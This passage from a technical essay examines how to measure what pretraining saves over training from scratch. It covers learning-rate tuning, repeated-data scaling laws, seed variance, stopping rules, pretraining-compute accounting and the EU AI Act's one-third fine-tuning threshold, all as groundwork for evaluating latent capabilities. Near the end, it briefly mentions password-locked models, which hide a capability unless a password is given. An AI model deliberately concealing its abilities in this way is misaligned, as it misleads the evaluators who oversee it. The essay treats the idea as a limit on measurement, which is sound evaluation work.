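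*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result with a similar detector. After about 12 passes through COCO, ImageNet pretraining was 7.9 points ahead of training from scratch. The lead fell to 3.9 points after 24 passes and to half a point after 72, when ImageNet pretraining scored 41.9 and training from scratch scored 41.4. But a longer schedule doesn't remove every benefit of pretraining. A network pretrained on about a billion Instagram photographs scored 42.8 after 72 passes, and its lead over ImageNet pretraining had grown.

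The 2018 study also tested smaller training sets to find when a network trained from scratch has too little data. With 35,000 COCO images, the pretrained and from-scratch networks both reached 36.3 AP. With 10,000 images, less than a tenth of the full set, the pretrained network reached 26.0 AP after 60,000 steps, and the from-scratch network reached 25.9 after 220,000. Pretraining still cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.7, but it hardly changed the final score.

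With fewer than 10,000 COCO images, the from-scratch network did worse than the pretrained one, scoring 9.3 against 16.0 with 3,500 images and 3.5 against 9.9 with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it fitted the training images as well as the pretrained network did, but it did worse on new ones. It also did worse on PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, where it scored 77.6 after 144,000 steps and the pretrained network scored 82.7 after 18,000. VOC has 15,000 training images, more than the 10,000 that were enough on COCO. The team suspected that the number of labelled objects matters too, since a VOC image has about 2.3 and a COCO image about 7.

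In the experiments with less data, He and colleagues searched for the best settings for the pretrained network and reused them for the from-scratch network. This favours pretraining, so the cases in which the from-scratch network caught up are convincing, but those in which it failed to are less so. When the team searched for settings that suited the from-scratch network on 1,000 images, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4, still far below the pretrained network's 9.9.

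Three years later, *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tuned the settings separately for each kind of starting weights. It allowed pretrained networks up to 100 passes through COCO and networks trained from scratch up to 400.

| Starting weights | AP, smaller network | AP, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet with labels | 47.9 | 49.3 |
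| Pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images (BEiT) | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| Pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Networks trained from random weights scored up to 1.4 points higher than those with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, although every pretrained network learned about four times faster. With the larger network, BEiT and MAE pretraining scored 2.6 points higher than random weights, even though the from-scratch run was strong. (BEiT also relied on a component trained on about 250 million other images.) A weak from-scratch run would not have shown which pretraining only saved time and which also produced a better detector.

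The three COCO studies all come from Facebook AI Research and share several authors. They also used networks and pretraining sets that are tiny by current standards, so their results don't show how much of a pretrained language model's advantage would disappear if the from-scratch model were trained longer.

### Settings that suit random weights

The Google study *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared fine-tuning with training from scratch for 16 networks on 12 image classification datasets. Networks with random weights generally did best with a higher learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They also needed more weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The team searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for fine-tuning and from 0.001 to 1 for random weights. An experimenter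 who used the fine-tuning range for both would never have tried rates above 0.1.

Li and colleagues found the same tendency in their detectors. Training from random weights worked best with twice the weight decay of any pretrained network and twice the learning rate of most of them. A likely reason is that large updates destroy useful pretrained weights, which a randomly initialized network doesn't have yet.

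A new network trained with its own settings can do surprisingly well on little data. Fine-tuning was more accurate in 189 of the 192 combinations that Kornblith and colleagues tested, but the gap was sometimes tiny. Their best network identified car models with 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. El-Nouby and colleagues trained a new network on the same 8,144 photographs, and it scored 35.3%. The two studies used different architectures, so settings may not explain the whole difference, but a new network trained on those photographs can clearly score much higher than 35.3%.

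Comparing models at a single learning rate can even reverse a conclusion. In 2021, Lu and colleagues took a GPT-2 model pretrained on text, froze most of its weights, and trained the rest on tasks such as classifying images. They reported that this model matched or beat the same network trained from scratch, which suggested that it had learned some general-purpose computation from text. But they used a learning rate of 0.001 for nearly every task.

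Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and three runs at each rate. They picked the best rate for each method on data they kept separate from the final test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Pretrained, mostly frozen | Random weights, all trained | Pretrained, all trained |
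|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list operations | 46.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| Photographs, in small patches | 66.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Photographs, one pixel at a time | 54.7 | 62.0 | 67.8 |

The frozen model did worse than the from-scratch model on all four tasks. On the pixel task, a learning rate of 0.001 was just below the rate at which training all the weights broke down, and any lower rate in the sweep would have reversed the original ranking. On the list task, the methods ranked differently at every rate between 0.00001 and 0.001.

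The list task also had a data error. The original code cut every list off at 512 tokens, although the lists were up to 2,000 tokens long, and dropped the closing brackets, so no network could have solved the long ones.

Pretraining on text still gave a clear advantage on the pixel task, and a frozen pretrained network beat a frozen random one every time. Rothermel and colleagues also counted the steps each method needed to match the frozen pretrained model's score. With all weights trained, the pretrained model needed fewer steps than the from-scratch model on three tasks but more on the list task, where the savings ratio was therefore below 1.

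### When the data runs out

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when the amount of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained language models from scratch on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, repeating the text and enlarging the network each lowered the loss on new text at first, then raised it. The lowest loss they reached with these settings was 3.75 nats per token.

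They then made two changes. The first was far heavier weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual value, which they tuned along with the learning rate and the number of passes. Larger networks now always did better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The second was ensembling, which means training several networks from different random weights and averaging their predictions.

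Kim and colleagues had no compute budget at which to compare these methods, so they compared the limits that the losses approach. The limit for heavy weight decay alone is the 3.43 in the formula. They estimated a limit of 3.17 for ever larger ensembles of ever larger networks. Their ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17.

The 5.17 figure depends on fitting one curve to the limits of other curves, and it applies to an infinite ensemble, which nobody can train. The team did train an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, which reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. If a from-scratch chess model could reduce its data needs by the same factor, a savings ratio of 100 in chess tokens would fall to about 27.

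The compute ratio would move the other way. With the team's ensemble settings, training five such networks for 16 passes each through 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 370 times as many as one pass by a single 300-million-parameter network.

Fine-tuning can also benefit from careful training. Kim and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using smaller batches, repeated data and an ensemble of eight. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 39.2% for a standard run on 73 billion tokens. An experimenter who applies these methods only to the from-scratch model will understate the savings ratio. Copying the from-scratch settings to fine-tuning may not give the best results either, since heavier weight decay did not help here.

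### A scaling law for repeated data

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the usual single-pass law to runs that repeat their data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

D is now the number of distinct tokens, D′ is the number of further tokens that come from repeating them, and η is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. If r = D′/D is the number of extra passes, then

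η = (R\*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R\*)).

The first repeats are worth almost as much as fresh text because η is close to 1 when r is small. Later repeats add less and less, and the effective amount of data never exceeds D(1 + R\*). The formula reduces to the single-pass law when no text is repeated, and with endless repetition it gives the lowest loss a network of that size can get from that text.

The ceiling R\* depends on the network and the data:

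R\* = K · (D/N)^ρ · N^σ,

where the fit for repeated text gave ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Both exponents are negative, so repetition helps less when the network is larger or when it already has plenty of text per parameter.

In the chess example, the from-scratch copy has 1 billion parameters and needs 2 billion fresh tokens to match a model fine-tuned on 20 million. Suppose that fewer than 2 billion tokens of chess games exist, and that the constants for ordinary text also apply to chess.

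| Distinct chess tokens available | Passes needed | Tokens processed | Savings ratio in distinct tokens | Savings ratio in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 | 2 billion | 100 | 100 |
| 500 million | 4.3 | 2.2 billion | 25 | 110 |
| 100 million | 31 | 3.1 billion | 5 | 155 |
| 40 million | Cannot match | – | – | – |

"Pretraining saves 80% of the data" and "pretraining saves more than 99% of the compute" would both accurately describe the third row. In the last row, 40 million tokens repeated endlessly are equivalent to at most 1.8 billion fresh ones, which is not enough.

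These figures are rough. Qin and colleagues fitted the law to networks with 14 million to 600 million parameters, and its predictions for repeated data were typically off by about 3.5% of the loss. Near this example's target, an error that large corresponds to nearly a fifth more or fewer tokens. The formula also has no term for overfitting, so it implies that further passes never do harm, which is true only if the experimenter raises the weight decay as needed.

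Qin and colleagues fitted the same law to paraphrases and found that, for small networks, paraphrasing a small dataset helped more than repeating it. An experimenter should be careful with paraphrases in a savings comparison, because a pretrained language model wrote them. A network trained on them benefits from that model's pretraining and is no longer strictly a from-scratch model. The team also didn't count the compute used to generate the paraphrases in its totals.

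### Runs that fail by chance

Two from-scratch runs with the same data and settings can end very differently if they use different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks solving the longer sums and others failing almost completely.

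The same thing happened when the team trained networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. Most of the six-layer networks applied the correct rule to new sentences every time, but some applied the wrong one every time. An average over the seeds would describe a network that gets most but not all sentences right, which hardly any of the networks did.

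Zhao and colleagues separate the probability that a run succeeds from how well the successful runs do. Both usually rose gradually as networks grew, even where results from a single seed seemed to jump suddenly. Runs still split into successes and failures when the team measured loss on the task instead of accuracy. Training loss did not split this way, so variation between seeds is a bigger problem for a comparison that targets a specific skill than for one that targets average loss.

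Fine-tuning runs can also split into successes and failures. The team took a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained 80 versions on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions learned to answer in the required format, while others scored close to zero. When the team used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, there were no such failures. Experimenters should therefore use several seeds for both the fine-tuned and from-scratch models, though they can rarely vary the pretraining seed because there is usually only one pretrained model to test.

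If only some seeds reach the target, the from-scratch cost has more than one reasonable value. Suppose that a run succeeds with probability p, that a successful run costs c on average, and that the experimenter abandons a failing run once it has cost b. Someone who tries one seed after another can expect (1 − p)/p failures before the first success, so the expected cost is

c + b(1 − p)/p.

Suppose the target is a score on chess puzzles, and 3 of 12 from-scratch runs reach it, using an average of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations each. The experimenter stops the other nine at 2.4 × 10¹⁹. Fine-tuning always succeeds and takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷. If we count only the successful runs, the savings ratio is 100. But there are three failed runs for each success, so the expected compute to reach the target from scratch is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ + 3 × 2.4 × 10¹⁹ = 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which makes the ratio 700.

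Twelve seeds also leave p very uncertain. With 3 successes in 12 seeds, the 95% interval for p is 5% to 57%, which puts the second ratio between about 250 and 3,500. A report should give the number of seeds, how many succeeded, how much training the successful runs needed, and when the experimenter stopped the rest.

The higher figure is the better estimate of how much training a team would need, but the lower one is safer for a claim about latent capability. A successful run shows that this much training can teach the task, while the failures show that training can still go wrong from some starting weights. If pretraining only helps a model avoid those failures, it provides a reliable starting point, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model could already solve the puzzles.

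### When to stop

Experimenters use at least four rules to decide when to stop training the two models. They can train both for the same number of steps, train both with the same compute, train each until it stops improving (convergence), or stop each when it first reaches a preset target (first arrival).

The first two rules produce a gap in loss instead of a ratio. To get a ratio, the experimenter has to look back for the point where the fine-tuned model passed the from-scratch model's final loss. The next table shows this calculation for the chess task, with a pretrained model of 1 billion parameters and a from-scratch model half that size. The losses are invented, and every step covers the same number of tokens.

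| Stopping rule | Loss at which costs are compared | From-scratch tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Savings ratio in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (400 million tokens each) | 1.9 bits | 400 million | 2 million | 100 |
| Equal compute (2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations each) | 1.7 bits | 800 million | 5 million | 80 |
| First arrival at 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.4 billion | 20 million | 60 |
| Convergence | 1.4 bits | 8 billion | 400 million | 10 |

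The same two models give ratios from 10 to 100, depending on the rule. Under the equal-steps and equal-compute rules, the target is whatever performance the from-scratch model reaches before it finishes training, so a smaller budget makes the target easier and, in this example, the saving larger. Under convergence, the fine-tuned model uses 95% of its tokens to gain the last tenth of a bit, so the ratio depends on how long the experimenter is willing to keep training for small improvements.

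First arrival fits the definition of a savings ratio best, because both models have to reach a target set independently of either run. But loss often falls sharply when the learning rate drops near the end of a run, so a model halfway through a long schedule does worse than one that has finished a schedule half as long. Training separate models with schedules of different lengths solves this problem, and the first arrival is then the shortest schedule that reaches the target.

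For the COCO detectors, the shortest schedules that reached 40.3 AP were 180,000 steps with pretraining and 360,000 without, a ratio of 2. The ratio might be higher if an even shorter fine-tuning run could reach 40.3. For 41.1 AP, the pretrained and from-scratch detectors both needed 540,000 steps, so the ratio was 1.

Kornblith and colleagues also trained separate models for different numbers of steps to see how quickly each method reached 90% of the best odds of a correct answer. On average across the datasets, fine-tuning took 1,151 steps and training from scratch took 19,531, a 17-fold difference. Final accuracy on cars differed by only 0.6 points, so fine-tuning can save many steps even when the two methods end up almost equally accurate.

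### Does tuning count as a cost?

Careful tuning also uses compute. In the study by Li and colleagues, the tuning procedure for the smaller network called for nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then four values of another setting. This took 425 passes through COCO for a pretrained network and 1,300 for a new one, not counting any extension of the search. If the final runs last 100 and 400 passes, the savings ratio is 4 when tuning is excluded and 3.2 when it is included.

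The effect there is small because the team tuned both sides in much the same way, but it can be very large otherwise. Suppose that in the chess comparison, where the ratio is 100, an experimenter tunes the fine-tuning with 20 full-length trials but tunes the from-scratch model with 20 trials of a twentieth of the full length. Counting the trials doubles the from-scratch total and multiplies the fine-tuning total by 21, so the ratio falls to 9.5. If the experimenter instead takes the fine-tuning settings from a published recipe and runs 20 full-length trials from scratch, the ratio rises to 2,100.

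Both numbers depend mostly on which recipe someone else had already worked out, and not much on chess. Working out those recipes also took compute. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 H100 hours to establish their scaling laws, and anyone can now use the results without repeating that work.

A claim about latent capability concerns how much training teaches the task, not how long people took to find good settings, so it makes more sense to leave hyperparameter tuning out of both sides of the ratio and report it separately. Someone who wants to know what it would take to replace a pretrained model should include tuning on both sides. In either case, the search has to be good enough to find suitable settings for both models. Li and colleagues widened their search range whenever the best value lay at its edge. This is a better safeguard than giving both models the same number of trials,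 because a range chosen for fine-tuning may not contain the settings a new network needs.

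## Should the compute spent on pretraining be counted?

Counting pretraining can change a savings ratio by a factor of thousands, because pretraining usually takes far more compute than any later training. The chess ratio changed by a factor of up to about 20 when hyperparameter tuning was counted. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

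### Marginal, full and amortised accounting

As before, P is the pretraining compute, F is the fine-tuning compute and S is the from-scratch compute. The savings ratio depends on how much of P the experimenter adds to F:

- Marginal accounting adds none of it, so the ratio is S/F.
- Full accounting adds all of it, so the ratio is S/(P + F).
- Amortised accounting divides it equally among the n tasks that people use the pretrained model for, so the ratio is S/(P/n + F).

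Full accounting is amortised accounting with a single task. As n grows, the amortised ratio approaches the marginal one.

Take the 7-billion-parameter model from the scaling-law example, whose pretraining took 8.4 × 10²² operations. Suppose that fine-tuning it on a task takes 10¹⁹ operations, or about 240 million tokens, and that a specialised from-scratch model reaches the same target level with 10²¹. The marginal ratio is 100. The full ratio is

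10²¹ / (8.4 × 10²² + 10¹⁹) ≈ 0.012.

Fine-tuning therefore saves 99% of the compute under one rule and uses 84 times as much under the other. The amortised ratio reaches 1 when P/n + F = S, which gives

n = P/(S − F) = 8.4 × 10²² / 9.9 × 10²⁰ ≈ 85.

With 85 such tasks, pretraining has paid for itself.

Marginal accounting suits someone who has just downloaded the model. The 8.4 × 10²² pretraining operations are already done whether or not this person fine-tunes the model, so they can't affect which option takes less compute. Hernandez and colleagues leave pretraining out of their compute comparison for this reason, and say that doing so makes sense for anyone building on an existing model such as GPT-3.

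A developer who hasn't pretrained a model can still avoid spending compute on pretraining, so the sunk-cost argument doesn't apply. If the developer needs only this one task, the pretraining compute should be counted in full, and training the specialised model saves almost 99% of the compute.

But few developers pretrain a large model for only one task, so there is a case for amortising the pretraining compute over all the tasks that share it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. If 80,000 tasks shared the pretraining in the example, each share would be about 10¹⁸ operations, a tenth of the fine-tuning compute, and the ratio would be 90. Real shares would be larger, because Llama is a family of separately pretrained models and many of the versions presumably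 do similar jobs.

Equal shares are only one way to divide the pretraining compute. Suppose that ten tasks use the model. Nine are like the one above, and the tenth would take 10²³ operations from scratch but also needs only 10¹⁹ for fine-tuning. Pretraining and ten fine-tuning runs take 8.41 × 10²² operations in total, while training ten specialised models would take 1.09 × 10²³, so pretraining saves compute overall. With equal shares, each of the nine smaller tasks has a ratio of 0.12. If each task's share is proportional to the compute it saves, their ratio is 1.3. A developer can avoid this arbitrary choice by comparing totals. Pretraining saves compute if P is less than the sum of S − F over all the tasks.

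P depends on what the developer includes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, found that final training runs took up a minority of research and development compute at three AI companies. If the experiments behind the model count as part of its pretraining, P more than doubles and the full ratio in the example falls below 0.006. But the same experiments may also have helped with later models, so their compute also needs to be divided among the models they helped.

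### When the from-scratch model also needs pretraining

The specialised model takes only 10²¹ operations to train because it doesn't have to learn anything beyond its task. If the task requires a general command of language, the from-scratch model needs general pretraining too. By the loss law, matching the 7-billion-parameter model on general text takes at least 4.5 × 10²² operations. The table leaves out the from-scratch model's specialised training because it adds so little.

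| From-scratch model | From-scratch compute | Marginal ratio | Full ratio | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10²¹ | 100 | 0.012 | 85 |
| With its own general pretraining | 4.5 × 10²² | 4,500 | 0.54 | 2 |

The pretrained model and its fine-tuning are the same in both rows. The marginal ratio rises to 4,500 because it now includes general pretraining for the from-scratch model but not for the fine-tuned one. Like the ratio for rebuilding a model in two stages, it reflects the compute needed to build a replacement rather than the difficulty of the task.

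The full ratio of 0.54 barely depends on the task either. It is the 54% from the scaling-law example, so it reflects only how far the 7-billion-parameter model was from compute-optimal. Any task that takes little compute to fine-tune would give the same figure.

Breaking even at two tasks assumes that the builder would pretrain a new general model for each one. A sensible builder would pretrain once and share the result. The compute-optimal model has 20 billion parameters, so fine-tuning it on the same number of tokens takes 2.8 times as much compute. If both sides share their pretraining, the smaller model takes less compute in total only after about 2,200 tasks. (Counting the compute used to run the finished models could change the answer again, as in the data-curation company's estimate.)

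### Pretraining cost as evidence of latent capability

Amortising pretraining compute over all of a model's uses makes the savings ratio rise with each new use, even though the weights haven't changed. Whether the model had a capability before fine-tuning can't depend on how many other people fine-tune it later, so the amortised ratio is no use as evidence that it did.

A more serious problem with full accounting is that it counts pretraining as compute spent learning the task, when the evaluator suspects that pretraining produced the capability. If the 7-billion-parameter model already reaches the target level without fine-tuning, F is zero, but its full ratio is still only S/P, or 0.012. A randomly initialised network, which cannot yet do the task, has a ratio 84 times higher, at 1, because it has no pretraining to count.

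The same thing happens with the three invented tasks from the first comparison, where pretraining took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

| Task | Marginal ratio | Full ratio | Similar tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting chess moves | 100 | 0.10 | 11 |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1 | 0.001 | Never |
| Writing formal proofs | 50 | 8.3 | 1 |

Counting pretraining compute hides how much pretraining helps the model learn chess, and adding unrelated cooking text to the pretraining data would hide it further. Formal proofs still have a high ratio, because learning them from scratch takes ten times as much compute as all of pretraining. This shows that training on general text and then some proofs takes less compute than training on proofs alone, but not whether the model could write proofs before it was fine-tuned on them.

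Pretraining raises the marginal ratio only when it makes the task easier to learn, so leaving pretraining compute out of the count doesn't make every heavily pretrained model look capable. If someone had spent 8.4 × 10²² operations training the network to predict random characters, it would probably need about as much fine-tuning as a new network, or more if its weights had ossified, and its marginal ratio would be 1 or lower.

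But pretraining can do that without teaching the task, as the card game showed. Hernandez and colleagues mention earlier research in which models designed to be easy to fine-tune learned better from a few examples. A developer could use a lot of compute to build such a model and get a high marginal ratio on an unfamiliar task.

Adding the pretraining compute to the fine-tuning compute would lower the savings ratio just as much for a model that could already do the task as for one that merely learned it quickly, so it wouldn't help distinguish them. A better check is to compare the model with another that was pretrained with the same amount of compute, but on data containing nothing relevant to the task. If a model pretrained without any chess also learns chess a hundred times faster than a network trained from scratch, the saving isn't evidence that the original model learned anything about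 chess in pretraining.

For a claim about latent capability, then, S/F is the right ratio to start from, though a high value still needs explaining.

### Fine-tuning compute as a fraction of pretraining compute

Some people would rather report F/P, which doesn't require a from-scratch model. Harding and Sharadin suggest it as indirect evidence of a prior ability. Fine-tuning compute and pretraining compute are both proportional to the number of parameters, which cancels, so F/P is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. In the worked example, it is 240 million divided by 2 trillion, or 0.012%.

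Longer pretraining therefore shrinks F/P, as the cooking text did in the first comparison. If the same 7-billion-parameter network had trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the same fine-tuning run would have used 0.0016% as much compute as pretraining, but according to the loss law, the network would have been only slightly better.

Training with a small fraction of the pretraining compute can also produce large changes. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on UL2R, a method that continues training with a different mixture of objectives. The report describes drastic improvements on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

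Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives a more prominent example. OpenAI's o1-high is a counterpart of GPT-4o with further training in reasoning. This training took a small amount of extra compute, but it raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark from 50% to 95%.

The extra training doesn't explain all of the gain, because part of it came from letting o1-high think for longer before answering. The training may have brought out reasoning that GPT-4o could already do, or taught it new ways to reason. A small F/P is compatible with either.

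F/P is still worth reporting alongside S/F, because together they give the full ratio:

S/(P + F) = (S/F) / (1 + P/F).

In the worked example, that is 100/8,401, or 0.012. A reader who has both numbers can apply whichever accounting rule suits the decision.

### Equivalent pretraining compute

The pretraining compute, P, counts every pretraining token equally, whether or not it helped with the target task, and outsiders often don't know P. An alternative is to estimate how much training on target-domain data would have given the same benefit as the pretraining.

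*The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023) used an early version of this idea to study developers who start a new general model from an old one. Its "adjusted compute" is the compute that a model trained from scratch would need to match the recycled one. Epoch AI concluded that recycling often reduces training costs but is unlikely to increase capabilities more than modestly.

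Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, assign a figure to a pretrained model before any further training. They wanted to choose the learning rate and batch size for continued pretraining, and the best settings depend on how far the model has already progressed. Their method has three steps:

1. Train small networks from random weights on the new data and fit a curve to their losses, L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−γ), where C is compute and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.
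2. Measure the pretrained model's loss on the same data, L_init.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches that loss, C_pre = (a/(L_init − L₀))^(1/γ).

The team adds C_pre, the equivalent pretraining compute, to the compute planned for continued pretraining and picks the settings that suit the total.

One of their models had 8 billion parameters and was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula. The new data was 82% general text, 9% mathematics and 9% code. The model's loss on this data was 2.08, which corresponds to a C_pre of 7.0 × 10²⁰ operations, about one four-hundredth of the compute used in pretraining.

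Some of that gap comes from training a small model for a long time. According to the loss law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal model could have matched this one on ordinary text with about a third of the compute. That leaves a factor of roughly 130, which must come from differences between the old and new data, different training methods, or errors in the fitted curve. The curve is a likely source of error, because the small networks had only 100 million and 500 million parameters.

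The team compared its method with two simpler ones, one that ignored the earlier training and one that counted all of its compute. The table shows average benchmark scores after continued pretraining. The second model is a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| Compute assumed for earlier training | 8-billion-parameter model | Mixture-of-experts model |
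|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Actual pretraining compute | 51.1 | 56.8 |
| Equivalent pretraining compute | 51.3 | 56.9 |

Ignoring the earlier training clearly led to worse settings. But the other two methods did almost equally well, even though their estimates for the 8-billion-parameter model differed by a factor of 400. The 0.1-point difference for the mixture-of-experts model is negligible, since the paper also reports an average of 57.9 for the same model and settings in another comparison. The experiment is good evidence that some allowance for pretraining is needed, but weak evidence that 7.0 × 10²⁰ is the right amount.

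C_pre is the compute needed to reach, from scratch, the loss that the pretrained model has already reached. It is attractive for a savings comparison because measuring it doesn't require fine-tuning, which might create the capability it was supposed to detect. An outside evaluator who can measure the model's loss doesn't need to know P, and pretraining on irrelevant text doesn't raise C_pre unless it lowers the loss on the target data.

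Using C_pre instead of the actual pretraining compute also changes F/P greatly. Zhou and colleagues used 2.1 × 10²¹ operations for continued pretraining, which is less than 1% of the actual pretraining compute but three times C_pre. If C_pre and the new training add up, a from-scratch model would need 2.8 × 10²¹ operations to reach the same final loss, so the savings ratio would be 1.33. If the from-scratch model had to repeat all the original pretraining instead, the ratio would be 138.

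It is doubtful that the benefits of pretraining and fine-tuning simply add up. If they did, the effective data transferred would stay the same regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data, D_F, but in Python experiments by Hernandez and colleagues it grew as D_F^0.18. They extrapolated this law to a single character of fine-tuning data and estimated that a model of GPT-3's size, pretrained on text, starts with the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python.

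The same extrapolation for the 40-million-parameter model gives about 15 million characters, compared with 142 million after fine-tuning on 300,000 characters. If the extrapolation is roughly right, measuring before fine-tuning would have missed nine-tenths of the benefit.

C_pre can show that a model already predicts the target data well, but a low value doesn't rule out a latent capability, especially one that ordinary prompts don't reveal. For example, a password-locked model has a high loss on correct answers when the prompt lacks the password, so its C_pre on those answers would be low.

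Fitting the curve also takes compute. Zhou and colleagues used 8.15 × 10²⁰ operations on small networks for each architecture. This was 92% less than searching for settings directly on the 8-billion-parameter model, but almost as much as training the specialised model in the worked example. They warn that a very narrow domain may need its own curve, so an evaluator interested in virology couldn't safely reuse theirs.

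### The European one-third rule

The fraction F/P also appears in European regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model might count as the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) suggest that they do if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

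The obligations became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed for a given modification is usually proportional to the number of parameters. A fixed threshold would cover smaller modifications of large models. With a relative threshold, the parameter count cancels, as it does in F/P, so the rule compares amounts of training data.

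A modifier of the 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 6 trillion tokens, would have to train it on more than 2 trillion further tokens to become a provider. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. If the 8-billion-parameter model is in the second group, this lowers its threshold to about 690 billion tokens.

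The same guidelines use a form of full accounting to identify models that may pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. This total includes fine-tuning, the training behind any existing weights that the developer reused, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer later discarded most of that data. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a teacher model whose outputs the new model learned from, however much compute that training took.

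The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model significantly, but Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a threshold of 15% for reporting rules under a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. They sought the smallest amount of further training that would detectably improve a model, and took a 2% fall in loss as the sign of improvement. Assuming that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, they calculated that this takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144).

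An exponent of about 0.15 describes only the reducible part of the loss, but it was applied to the whole loss. At a loss of 2.065, the loss law used in the worked example implies that a 2% fall takes about 2.8 times as much compute. Neither this estimate nor the one based on the 0.15 exponent applies well to narrow fine-tuning, which can change one skill a great deal while barely changing the average loss on general text.

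In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) treat compute as only a proxy for a change in behaviour. They point out that some fine-tuning methods use less compute than others, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one. They recommend experiments that vary the amount and method of modification and measure how the model's capabilities change. Regulators could then set a compute threshold for a given method if compute predicted the change well enough.

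The one-third rule decides who has to comply with certain obligations. It doesn't imply that a model already had a capability just because the modification was below the threshold. An evaluator who used it that way would have to say that anything the 8-billion-parameter model learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of virology was already latent.

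## What if no from-scratch model can reach the target?

For many abilities that evaluators care about, such as solving multi-step problems in English, a new network trained only on examples of the task never gets close to the target level. There is then no from-scratch cost S to divide by the fine-tuning cost F, so the ratio is infinite or undefined, depending on how one treats a failed run.

### A score of 1.1%

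In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with the GSM8K mathematics questions. They adapted the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to the task in several ways, from writing a short prompt to updating every weight on 395,000 worked problems. They did the same with a randomly initialised copy. The table gives the best score each starting point reached on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

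| Starting weights | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Pretrained | 67.6% | 68.5% |

Many of the successes behind the 26.6% are probably accidental. IFEval checks rules that a simple program can verify, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas, and gibberish without commas passes the second check.

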